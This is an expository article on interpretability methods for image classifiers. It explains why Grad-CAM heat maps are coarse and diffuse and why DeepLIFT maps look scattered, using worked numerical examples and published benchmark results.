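# Redundancy and coarseness in Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT explanations of neural classifiers

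## What a heat map of a classifier's decision shows

A heat map of a classifier's decision uses colour, usually laid over the input image, to show how much each part of the image contributed to one output of a neural network. Grad-CAM, published in 2016, and DeepLIFT, published in 2017, are two well-known methods for computing such maps. Users find that Grad-CAM maps tend to be soft blobs, that DeepLIFT maps of photographs often look like scattered specks, and that either method can return almost the same map for two different classes. These problems come partly from the methods' arithmetic and partly from the networks and photographs, and telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of how the maps are computed.

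### From a photograph to a class score

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) gave a classifier a photograph of a pomeranian with a tennis ball, and it answered "pomeranian". A classifier is a program that takes in an image and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. They had trained theirs on 1.3 million labelled images in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large public collection.

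Their classifier is a convolutional network, which processes the image in layers, each turning one set of grids of numbers into another. The first layer slides 96 filters, each a 7-by-7 pattern of weights, over the 224-by-224-pixel image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and sets any negative sum to zero. Each filter produces a grid of responses, called a feature map, with high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern and zeros where it does not. A pooling step then keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grids. They are 55 by 55 cells after the first layer and 6 by 6 at the top of the convolutional part, where there are 256 of them.

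Training, rather than a programmer, determines which patterns the filters detect. Zeiler and Fergus examined which image patches activated which feature maps and found corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. One fifth-layer map responded to seemingly unrelated patches that all had grass in the background.

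The final layers combine these responses into a single number per class, the class score. A last step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. A class's probability can therefore rise without any more evidence for that class, because the other scores have fallen. Suppose there were only two classes, with a score of 4 for "pomeranian" and 2 for "tennis ball". The probability of "pomeranian" is then 88%. If the tennis-ball score drops to 0 and the pomeranian score stays at 4, the probability rises to 98%. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this as their reason for using the raw score when they generated artificial images of a class, and they used the raw score for their heat maps too.

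### Gradients and attributions

An attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. A heat map is an attribution drawn over the image, which researchers often call a saliency map.

The simplest way to make a heat map is to use the gradient, which measures how much the class score changes for a small change in the input. If making one pixel brighter by one unit raises the pomeranian score from 4.00 to 4.02, the gradient at that pixel is about 0.02. Testing all 150,528 input values of a colour image one at a time would be slow, but backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradient for all of them in a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues drew the plain gradient map by ignoring the sign of each value and keeping the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.

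Their justification starts with a simpler case, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but for very small changes to a given image, its score behaves approximately like a weighted sum, with the gradient as the weights. A large value therefore marks a pixel where a small change would change the score a lot.

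Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a gradient describes what change would make an image more or less like a car, whereas most people looking at a heat map want to know what in the image is evidence for a car. A pixel can be part of the decisive evidence and still have a gradient near zero, because the score has already levelled off.

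Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT differ from the plain gradient map in different ways. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) carries the gradient back only as far as the last convolutional layer, where it sets a weight for each feature map. It then adds up the weighted feature maps, keeps the positive values and enlarges the resulting small grid to cover the photograph. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a reference, a neutral input that the user chooses, such as an all-black picture. It passes the difference in the output back through the layers and divides it among the individual pixels, so that the shares add up to the whole difference.

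### Words for what goes wrong

A map is *coarse* when it has too few independent cells to mark small details. Grad-CAM on VGG, a widely used family of classifiers, produces a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide. If a traffic light in the photograph is 15 pixels tall, one cell can cover the whole light, and the map cannot show which lamp is lit.

*Diffuse* is a separate complaint, meaning that the map spreads credit over a large share of the input. A heat map of a beach photograph that highlights sand, water and sky alike is diffuse at any resolution. A coarse map is not necessarily diffuse, since it may put all its credit in one cell out of 196.

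At the other extreme, a fine-grained map is *scattered* when its scores change sharply from pixel to pixel and form no readable shape. In a map of a cat photograph, for example, one hair might get a high score and the next almost none, with no ear or face visible. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows plain gradient maps for images of a bowl of ramen and an octopus, and compares both maps to the afterimage left by looking at the sun.

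Evidence is *redundant* when several parts of an input would each be enough to produce the same output. In a photograph of a flock of sheep, any one animal might be enough for the classifier to output the label "sheep".

*Duplicate maps* are nearly identical maps for different classes. Selvaraju and colleagues show an example using a photograph of a cat and a dog and Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values during the backward pass. The maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are very hard to tell apart. Their Grad-CAM maps of the same photograph highlight the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer".

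Redundancy exists in the photograph and in how the classifier uses it, before anyone draws a map, while duplication occurs in the maps. Guided Backpropagation gives duplicate maps for "cat" and "dog" on the cat-and-dog photograph, although it contains only one of each animal. A photograph of ten sheep and a dog may hold a lot of redundant evidence for "sheep" and still give quite distinct maps for "sheep" and "dog". A remedy for one problem may therefore do nothing for the other.

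### Faithful to the model, usable by a person

People want a heat map to be faithful, meaning that its scores reflect what the model computes, and useful for tasks such as spotting a mistake or deciding whether to trust an answer. Selvaraju and colleagues expect these goals to conflict, because a complete description of the network would be perfectly faithful but nobody could read it.

A heat map can look neat and plausible without explaining the classifier's decision. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3. A map that highlights the whole digit and nothing else doesn't help explain why the classifier chose 3 rather than 8 or 9. A better map highlights the horizontal bar in the middle and the empty space on the left where an 8 would have a stroke.

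Researchers often grade heat maps by checking whether the hottest point falls inside a box a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, object that this measures how well the map matches human judgement. A classifier may have learned to recognise cows by the grass they stand on, or cars by the road, and a faithful map would then highlight the grass or the road and score badly.

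When a heat map looks odd, the user has no correct map to compare it with. Molnar ran Grad-CAM on a picture of a dog sitting with a book, which the classifier had labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%, and the map marked only the area around the book. The map may be wrong, or the classifier may really have relied on something near the book.

One way to check a heat map is to build a classifier whose reasons are known in advance. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes a network trained to separate cats from cars, with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels added to the corner of every training image of a car. The network learned to rely on the square: its accuracy was 98% on test images with the square and 63% on images without it. On images with the square, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the square every time, and that of the gradient map did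 so 96% of the time. The maps were right to highlight the corner, even though a person would find it an absurd place to look for a car. Grad-CAM's hottest point was also in that corner on 92% of the images without the square. Birchfield counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, but it might also mislead someone who sees only the blank corner. The figures are better treated as an illustration than as proof, because the network is tiny and the preface says that an AI model wrote the book.

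### Covering things up and taking them away

For ordinary classifiers, where nobody has planted a known reason for the decision, the usual check is to change the image and watch the output. The most direct version is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a dog with a ball and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". In their photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering, but the output depended most on the wheel, so a strong response inside the network does not necessarily mean a strong influence on the output.

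Researchers often judge other explanation methods against occlusion because it intervenes on the real model. Selvaraju and colleagues compared how Grad-CAM and occlusion rank image regions in 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation with occlusion, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is the more faithful of the two. It is by this measure, but a correlation of 0.254 is still far from agreement.

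Occlusion is itself a flawed yardstick when evidence is redundant. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a toy network with two inputs, whose output reaches its maximum when either input is on. When both are on, switching one off changes nothing, so occlusion gives each a contribution of zero. The gradient is also zero. Similarly, covering one sheep in a picture of a flock can leave a classifier's score for "sheep" almost unchanged.

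The deletion test removes parts of the image one after another without putting them back. In the version that Petsiuk and colleagues popularised, the tester ranks the pixels by their scores in the heat map, sets the top few to a constant value, runs the classifier again, records the probability of the class, and repeats until no pixels are left. The result is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and the tester takes a reading after each quarter of the pixels. One map gives 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, for an area of about 0.21, and another gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, for an area of about 0.54. The first map did better because removing the pixels it ranked highest lowered the probability more.

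The test has many variants. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) traces it back to Samek and colleagues, and stops after removing 15% of the pixels. It also runs the test in reverse, removing the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case the probability should stay high if the map is good. *EvalAttAI* (2023) adds a sensible control by putting random noise through the same procedure in place of a map, and a real map has to score better than the noise.

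A pixel cannot be deleted, only given another value, and no value is neutral, as *A matter of attitude* (2023) observes. That paper tried both black and white, and maps of the pixels with a negative gradient did better with white, as one would expect if brightening those pixels lowers the score. Blurring avoids hard edges, but Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier fills in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so they used constant values for deletion. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) still replaces the pixels with a heavily blurred copy, so areas from the two procedures are not comparable. The classifier was also not trained on images altered in these ways, so its probability may fall because the evidence is gone or only because the image is unlike those it was trained on.

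Deletion handles redundant evidence better than covering one patch at a time. Suppose a map ranks one sheep in a flock highest, followed by the grass. As regions are deleted in that order, the probability of "sheep" will stay high until the last animal is removed, so the map will score badly. If a map ranks the whole flock first, the probability will fall steeply, even though no single sheep was necessary for the classification.

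## Why Grad-CAM maps are coarse

Grad-CAM computes a small grid of numbers, often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14, and enlarges it into the smooth colour map that users see. The grid limits how small a detail the map can show, and the enlargement makes that limit harder to notice. In some networks, the method also loses information about position through averaging, which can make the coloured area larger than the area the classifier relied on.

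### How Grad-CAM computes a map

Grad-CAM extends an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) presented in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM only works on classifiers with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map over all its cells, a step called global average pooling, and the class score is a weighted sum of these averages. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the response of feature map k in row i and column j, Z the number of cells in the grid, and wₖ the weight of feature map k for the class in question. With Σ meaning "add up over", the score is

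score = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The order of addition makes no difference, so one can also add up the weighted feature maps within each cell first and average over the cells afterwards. The values in the cells before that last averaging are the CAM map:

CAM(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)

Each value is exactly proportional to what its cell adds to the class score, leaving aside a constant term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero.

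Networks such as the original VGG instead end in several fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs, so no single weight links a feature map to a class. To use CAM on these networks, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by using gradients in place of the missing weights. It has five steps:

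1. Run the image through the network, and record the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and the class score y.
2. Backpropagate from y to that layer. This gives a gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients of each feature map over all its cells to get the weight of that feature map: αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results up and set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU: Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )
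5. Rescale the grid so that its highest value is 1, and enlarge it to the size of the photograph.

Setting negative values to zero makes Grad-CAM much better at locating objects. Selvaraju and colleagues left out this step and ran the ImageNet localisation test, which counts an image as an error unless the classifier names the object correctly and a box around the high-valued part of the map overlaps enough with the box a person drew. The error rate rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. They think negative cells usually belong to other objects in the picture.

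The rescaling in step 5 also removes information, because it stretches each map to the same range. A class with strong evidence and a class with almost none can both produce a map with a bright red centre.

### Forty-nine numbers for fifty thousand pixels

In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, each cell of a 7 by 7 map covers a 32 by 32 pixel square, four times the area of a cell in VGG's grid.

The cell also depends on a much wider area than the square it colours. In VGG-16, a common version of VGG, every convolutional filter covers 3 by 3 cells of the layer below. A cell in the second layer therefore depends on 5 by 5 pixels. Each pooling step doubles the distance between neighbouring cells, so later filters cover more of the photograph. After thirteen convolutional layers and the four pooling steps between them, a cell in the last grid depends on 196 by 196 pixels but colours only 16 by 16.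 Pixels near the middle of that area are connected to the cell by more paths and usually influence it more. Still, a hot cell means only that the network found something within a large region centred on that cell, possibly outside the coloured square.

Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that grid size matters. The classifier GoogLeNet ends in a 7 by 7 grid. They removed its last few convolutional layers, which left a 14 by 14 grid, then added one new layer and retrained the network. With five guesses allowed per image, the localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the shortened network was worse at naming the objects. They attribute the original's poor result to its 7 by 7 grid. That is plausible, but removing layers and retraining also changed the features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution.

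Coarse Grad-CAM maps are worst at capturing thin objects. Selvaraju and colleagues used 14 by 14 maps to train a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image. In one of their failed examples, the network missed the bicycles, and they suspect that the frames were too thin for the grid. In the other, it found two people's faces but not their clothes, which they attribute to faces being the most distinctive part. A finer grid might have helped with the bicycles, but it would not have made the classifier rely on clothes.

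Enlarging the map hides how coarse it is. A 7 by 7 map has only 49 values, but the finished picture has 50,176 coloured pixels. Grad-CAM fills them in by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of at most four nearby cells. If one cell has the value 1 and all its neighbours are 0, the colour fades evenly from the centre of that cell to nothing at the centres of its neighbours, 32 pixels away on each side. This makes a soft spot 64 pixels wide, whether the evidence was a 5-pixel eye or a 30-pixel head. The spot's outline doesn't follow the edges in the photograph, because the interpolation never uses the photograph. A map drawn as 49 plain squares would be uglier but less likely to be mistaken for an outline. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) also complain in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that the enlargement adds artefacts and obscures fine detail.

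### What gets lost when the gradients are averaged

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) identified another cause, independent of the number of cells. In step 3, Grad-CAM replaces all the gradients of a feature map with their average, which hides any differences in how the network treats the same response in different places.

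A strip of four cells and a single feature map are enough to show the effect. The feature map responds equally strongly in the first two cells, but the class score depends only on the first:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation (response) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by 0.25, which gives 1, 1, 0, 0. The second cell gets the same value as the first, although changing it slightly would not change the class score.

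HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position:

HiResCAM(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

In the example, this gives 4, 0, 0, 0. If the network ends in one fully connected layer, the gradients are that layer's weights. Apart from a constant, the class score is then 1·4 + 0·4 + 0·0 + 0·0 = 4, all of it from the first cell. Draelos and Carin prove that for networks with this ending, HiResCAM applied to the last convolutional layer always matches the calculation of the score. The guarantee applies to grid cells, each of which still depends on a wide area of pixels. It does not hold for networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG.

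Averaging can also remove evidence from the map. If the gradients in the example were 1, −1, 0, 0, their average would be zero and the Grad-CAM map would be blank, while HiResCAM would give 4, −4, 0, 0. In one of Draelos and Carin's photographs, the Grad-CAM map suggests that the network recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, but the HiResCAM map shows that it also relied on other parts of the scene.

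To see which error is more common, they trained two networks on PASCAL VOC, a photograph dataset with 20 object classes, and asked crowd workers to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class pairs, with five workers answering each question. Workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map smoother and rounder in all 20 classes, and bigger in 16. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM map bigger and 14% the HiResCAM map. For potted plants, 22% called the Grad-CAM map bigger and 68% the HiResCAM map. Averaging therefore usually produces a larger, rounder blob, but not for every kind of object.

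They also report the distance between each map and the locations the network used. Those locations are defined as the HiResCAM values, so HiResCAM's distance of zero follows from the proof. Grad-CAM's distance is well above zero in every class, but it only measures how far the two methods differ.

Grad-CAM's maps fitted the objects slightly better than HiResCAM's, although they are less faithful. On one of the networks, the overlap between the map and the object's outline (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) averaged 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin reject overlap as a way to grade explanation methods, for the same reason that Petsiuk and colleagues gave against scoring the hottest point. They add that once a method is known to be faithful, low overlap suggests that the network relies on the background.

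### When the averaging does no harm

Many popular classifiers do not have this problem at their last convolutional layer. If a network ends in global average pooling followed by one linear layer, the score depends on each feature map only through its average. A small increase in a response changes that average by the same amount at every position, so the gradient is wₖ/Z in every cell. Averaging the gradients therefore changes nothing, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map after rescaling. Standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end this way, according to Draelos and Carin, who had to build versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the pooling for their experiments. Switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM at the last layer of a standard ResNet will not make the maps sharper.

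A recent malware study shows how easily people can misread this agreement. In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) turned program files into images and trained a small classifier, MobileNetV2, to sort them into 17 families. On a scale from 0 to 1, their Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps differed by 0.00000004 on average and by 0.0000003 at most. They attribute this to the small 7-by-7 final grid, and cite Draelos and Carin for the idea that the two methods converge when the grid is small.

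The pooling is a better explanation. Draelos and Carin's proof depends on global average pooling, not on the size of the grid, and the two methods disagree on the strip of four cells above, which is far smaller than 7 by 7. Bhavikatti and Stamp's network applies global average pooling straight after its last convolutional layer. The proof as written doesn't cover this network, because it has two further layers after the pooling instead of one, but the same reasoning holds. The score still depends on each feature map only through its average, so the gradient is the same in every cell of that map. The two formulas must therefore give the same map, and the remaining differences are about the size of the rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic. The result therefore doesn't show how the methods would compare on a network with different layers after the last convolution.

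Pooling may also affect the size of the blobs by changing what the network learns. Zhou and colleagues compared GoogLeNet with average pooling and with max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each feature map. Max pooling encourages a network to find one distinctive part of an object, whereas average pooling encourages it to respond to every such part. The two versions classified about equally well, but the localisation error was 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling. Some of a map's breadth can therefore accurately show that the network has learned to respond over the whole object.

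### Finer grids in earlier layers

An obvious remedy for the small final grid is to compute the map at an earlier layer. In a typical network, an early layer might have a 56 by 56 grid, with 64 times as many cells as a 7 by 7 grid.

The cells of early layers detect edges and textures, which cats and dogs both have in plenty. Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" at every level of VGG-16 and found that they located the cat less accurately at shallower levels. Gradients also become erratic as they pass back through many layers, and Lee (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, attributes the noisy maps that gradient-based methods produce at intermediate layers to this. The averaging problem also returns below the last convolutional layer, where even a ResNet no longer has equal gradients in every cell, so a single average weight per feature map can be wrong in most of them.

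A user therefore needs a deep layer to see which object mattered and a shallow layer to see which part of it mattered. Most attempts to fix Grad-CAM try to combine deep and shallow layers.

#### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues proposed the first fix, Guided Grad-CAM, together with Grad-CAM. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the map from Guided Backpropagation, the fine-grained method that gives nearly the same picture for the cat and the dog. For "tiger cat", the product shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog.

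All the class-specific information in a Guided Grad-CAM map still comes from the coarse grid, even though the map looks detailed. Guided Backpropagation adds the fine lines, and it would add much the same lines for another class. The stripes may well have affected the classification, but they would probably appear in the map even if they hadn't. In Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison with occlusion, adding this detail raised the rank correlation only from 0.254 to 0.261, so by that measure it made the map hardly any more faithful.

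#### LayerCAM and Region-CAM

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, instead changed the weights so that shallow layers become usable. LayerCAM gives each cell its own weight, namely the gradient in that cell if it is positive and zero otherwise:

LayerCAM(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)) · Aₖ(i, j) )

This is HiResCAM without the negative gradients, and on the four-cell strip it also gives 4, 0, 0, 0. The method then merges the maps from several layers, so that deep layers give the rough location and shallow layers add the detail.

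LayerCAM appears to locate objects better than Grad-CAM. In *Region-CAM*, Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) report a result for their own method that implies LayerCAM is about 47% accurate on the ImageNet localisation test with one guess. Selvaraju and colleagues' figures for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 work out at 43.5%. The two teams did not use identical procedures, so the gap of about four points is only a rough guide. Cai and Abhayaratne also criticise LayerCAM maps for showing several separate hot spots on the same object.

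A map can fit the object better without explaining the classifier better. Cai and Abhayaratne's remedy, Region-CAM, groups the cells of the network's layers into patches with similar features and spreads the gradient information evenly within each patch. It reached 51.7% on the localisation test. On the PASCAL VOC training photographs, its overlap with the object outlines was 60.1%, compared with 46.5% for the original CAM. The crisp edges come from the grouping step, and as Cai and Abhayaratne observe, the boundaries it finds are the same for every class. This is very useful for cutting objects out of photographs, which was their aim, but the method fills in the rest of the object whether or not the classifier used it.

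In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) warn that high resolution can amplify noise when a map is only weakly tied to the class. They list Finer-CAM as a high-resolution method, but it contrasts similar classes rather than refining the grid.

#### RefineCAM

RefineCAM, from Domeniconi and colleagues, works with any method of the CAM family. The user picks a shallow layer, and RefineCAM computes a map there and at each selected deeper layer, enlarges the maps to the size of the photograph and multiplies them. A pixel keeps a high value only if its value is high in every layer's map. If its values in three layers are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.65, but a speck of noise with 0.9 in the shallow layer and 0.2 and 0.1 in the deeper ones ends up at 0.02. Multiplication can only lower a pixel's value, so if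 one layer's map misses an important region, RefineCAM cannot recover it.

To test it, Domeniconi and colleagues devised ARCC, a score from 0 to 1 that combines three measurements. The first is a version of the deletion test that compares removing the highest-ranked pixels with removing the lowest-ranked ones. The second measures how similar the map stays when the method is rerun on the photograph masked with that map. The third is higher for maps that cover less of the image. They validated ARCC on artificial images of small geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds. The backgrounds gave no clue to the class, so the correct map was known. Of the scores they compared, ARCC most closely tracked how similar a map was to the correct one.

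The table gives the average ARCC on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, before and after applying RefineCAM. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently; the study did not include plain Grad-CAM.

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
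| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

RefineCAM improved Grad-CAM++ on the three convolutional networks but made it worse on Swin-Tiny, a transformer. LayerCAM gained little, probably because it already works fairly well on shallow layers. Guided Grad-CAM got worse on every network. Its maps are already thin and scattered, so multiplying several of them may leave almost nothing.

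All the "before" maps in the table come from the shallowest layer, where these methods are weakest, and the table has no figures for the last-layer maps that most people use. RefineCAM clearly improves the shallow-layer maps, but whether it beats last-layer maps remains an open question.

The other reason is that ARCC responds to contrast. Domeniconi and colleagues took a Grad-CAM++ map and raised every value to the power of one eighth, which makes the map look much more spread out but leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged. The deletion part of the score stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. They present this as a strength, since a map that colours everything is less useful to a reader. But multiplying maps together increases contrast, so some of RefineCAM's improvement, which was at most 0.18, could come from darker surroundings rather than a better choice of pixels. Reporting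 the deletion part separately would show how much.

### Chest X-rays and the size of the finding

Coarseness matters most when the important thing in an image is small, as it often is in medicine. Researchers tested this on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. They trained 30 networks, combined their outputs to detect ten kinds of finding, and drew Grad-CAM maps for 668 X-rays not used in training. Two radiologists outlined the findings to provide the reference, and three others did so independently to provide a human benchmark for Grad-CAM. The researchers turned each map into an outline by keeping only the area where its values exceeded a threshold.

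For nine of the ten findings, Grad-CAM overlapped less with the reference than the comparison radiologists did. Its highest average overlap was 0.275, for an enlarged heart, compared with 0.712 for the radiologists. For lung lesions, its overlap was 0.027, which was 94% below the radiologists' figure. The exception was atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where Grad-CAM had 0.145 and the radiologists 0.122. That difference was not statistically significant, and the radiologists' low overlap suggests that even they cannot outline this finding consistently.

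The size of the finding explains some of this. If a lesion fills a quarter of one cell and the map highlights exactly that cell, the overlap is 0.25, and no map on that grid could do better except by chance in the interpolation. If a finding covers 4 by 4 cells and the map extends half a cell too far on each side, the overlap is 16/25, or 0.64. A thin tube that is a tenth of a cell wide can score at most about 0.1, even if the map follows it perfectly.

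Grad-CAM's overlap fell as findings became smaller, more elongated and more irregular in shape. The radiologists also did worse on small findings, but not on irregularly shaped ones. When an X-ray showed several instances of a finding, the Grad-CAM map often merged them into one large patch. The researchers suspect the cause is the 14 by 14 grid, which the method stretched over images about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered an area roughly 140 pixels square.

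A more lenient test counts a map as correct if its hottest point lies inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM passed this test for 90% of enlarged hearts, compared with 97% for the radiologists, so most of its poor overlap there came from outlining the right area inaccurately. For lung lesions, however, the hottest point was inside the outline only 22% of the time. A coarse grid can shift the hottest point slightly off a small target, but this probably doesn't account for so many misses.

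Some of the mismatches between the maps and radiologists' outlines may come from the networks themselves. The networks learned from labels for whole X-rays, which didn't mark where the abnormalities were. Draelos and Carin mention a classifier that used metal tokens on the X-ray to detect pneumonia. Because the benchmark compares maps with radiologists' outlines, it can't show whether a mismatch arose because the map was inaccurate or because the network relied on the wrong part of the image.

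One of its results is weak evidence that the networks are partly responsible for low overlap. Overlap was higher when the networks were more confident in the finding, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings and 0.69 for fluid around the lungs. The grid was the same size in every case, so it cannot explain the difference alone. But large, obvious findings may be easier both to detect and to overlap with, which would produce the same pattern even if the networks were not at fault. A more direct check would be to cover the lesion and run the networks again. If the score for "lung lesion" hardly changed, the networks had probably been relying on something else, and a map that highlighted another area could have been right.

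## Why DeepLIFT maps look scattered

DeepLIFT scores every pixel separately, so no small grid limits the detail of its maps. On photographs, however, the scores often switch between positive and negative from one pixel to the next, so the map shows scattered specks instead of recognizable parts such as an ear or a wheel. DeepLIFT corrects some faults of gradients, but it still uses the exact gradient at many points in a network. This causes some of the scatter, but not all of it.

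### How DeepLIFT divides up a difference

DeepLIFT explains why the class score for an image differs from the class score for the reference. The software runs both through the network and records the value of every unit, meaning every single number the network computes along the way. If a unit has the value t on the image and t⁰ on the reference, its difference from reference is

Δt = t − t⁰

The method then divides the difference in the class score among the inputs. Let C(x → t) be the contribution of input x to the difference in t. Shrikumar and colleagues require the contributions to add up exactly, a property they call summation-to-delta:

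Σᵢ C(xᵢ → t) = Δt

If the pomeranian score is 2 for a black picture and 12 for the photograph, the contributions of all the pixels must add up to 10.

Dividing a contribution by the difference in its input gives the multiplier:

m(x → t) = C(x → t) / Δx

A multiplier resembles a gradient, except that it describes the whole step from the reference to the image instead of a tiny change. Multipliers also combine as gradients do. If x affects t through the hidden units y₁, y₂ and so on, then

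m(x → t) = Σⱼ m(x → yⱼ) · m(yⱼ → t)

Thanks to this chain rule, one backward pass from the class score to the pixels is enough. All it needs is a multiplier for each kind of layer, and two rules supply most of them:

- **Linear rule.** In a convolutional or fully connected layer, the multiplier of each input is its weight. The constant that the layer adds to each weighted sum, called the bias, gets no credit, because it is the same for the image and the reference.
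- **Rescale rule.** For a function with a single input, such as ReLU, the multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input, Δy/Δx. When Δx is close to zero, the software uses the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

Shrikumar and colleagues also propose RevealCancel, an alternative to Rescale that treats positive and negative contributions separately. In their tests on simulated DNA, using RevealCancel in every layer gave noisier scores than keeping Rescale in the convolutional layers.

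### A unit worked by hand

Take a unit that computes y = ReLU(2a − b − 1), with the reference (0, 0) and the input (3, 2).

| | Reference | Input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2a − b − 1 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| y | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The Rescale rule gives the ReLU a multiplier of 3/4. The Linear rule gives a and b multipliers into the sum equal to their weights, 2 and −1. The chain rule then gives 2 · 3/4 = 1.5 for a and −1 · 3/4 = −0.75 for b. Multiplying these by the differences gives contributions of 4.5 from a and −1.5 from b, which add up to the output of 3.

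An older method, gradient times input, multiplies each input by its gradient. It gives 3 · 2 = 6 for a and 2 · (−1) = −2 for b. These add up to 4, one more than the output, because the calculation ignores the bias of −1.

With more than one unit, contributions can cancel. Suppose the class score is y plus the output of a second unit, ReLU(a + b − 2). The sum inside the second unit goes from −2 to 3 and its output from 0 to 3, so its ReLU has a multiplier of 3/5, or 0.6. The multiplier of a into the class score is 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, and that of b is −0.75 + 0.6 = −0.15. The contributions are 6.3 and −0.3, which again add up to the class score, 6. Input b subtracts 1.5 through the first unit and adds 1.2 through the second, but its net contribution of −0.3 makes it look almost irrelevant.

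### Crossing a threshold

Shrikumar and colleagues use a unit with a bias of −10, y = ReLU(x − 10), to show what finite differences improve. Its output is zero until x passes 10. The reference input is x = 0.

| x | Output y | Gradient times input | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

As the input rises from 9.9 to 10.1, the output barely changes, but gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10.1 because the gradient switches from 0 to 1. The DeepLIFT score rises smoothly with the output. A photograph puts many thousands of units near their thresholds, so such jumps could easily fill a gradient-times-input map with stray high scores.

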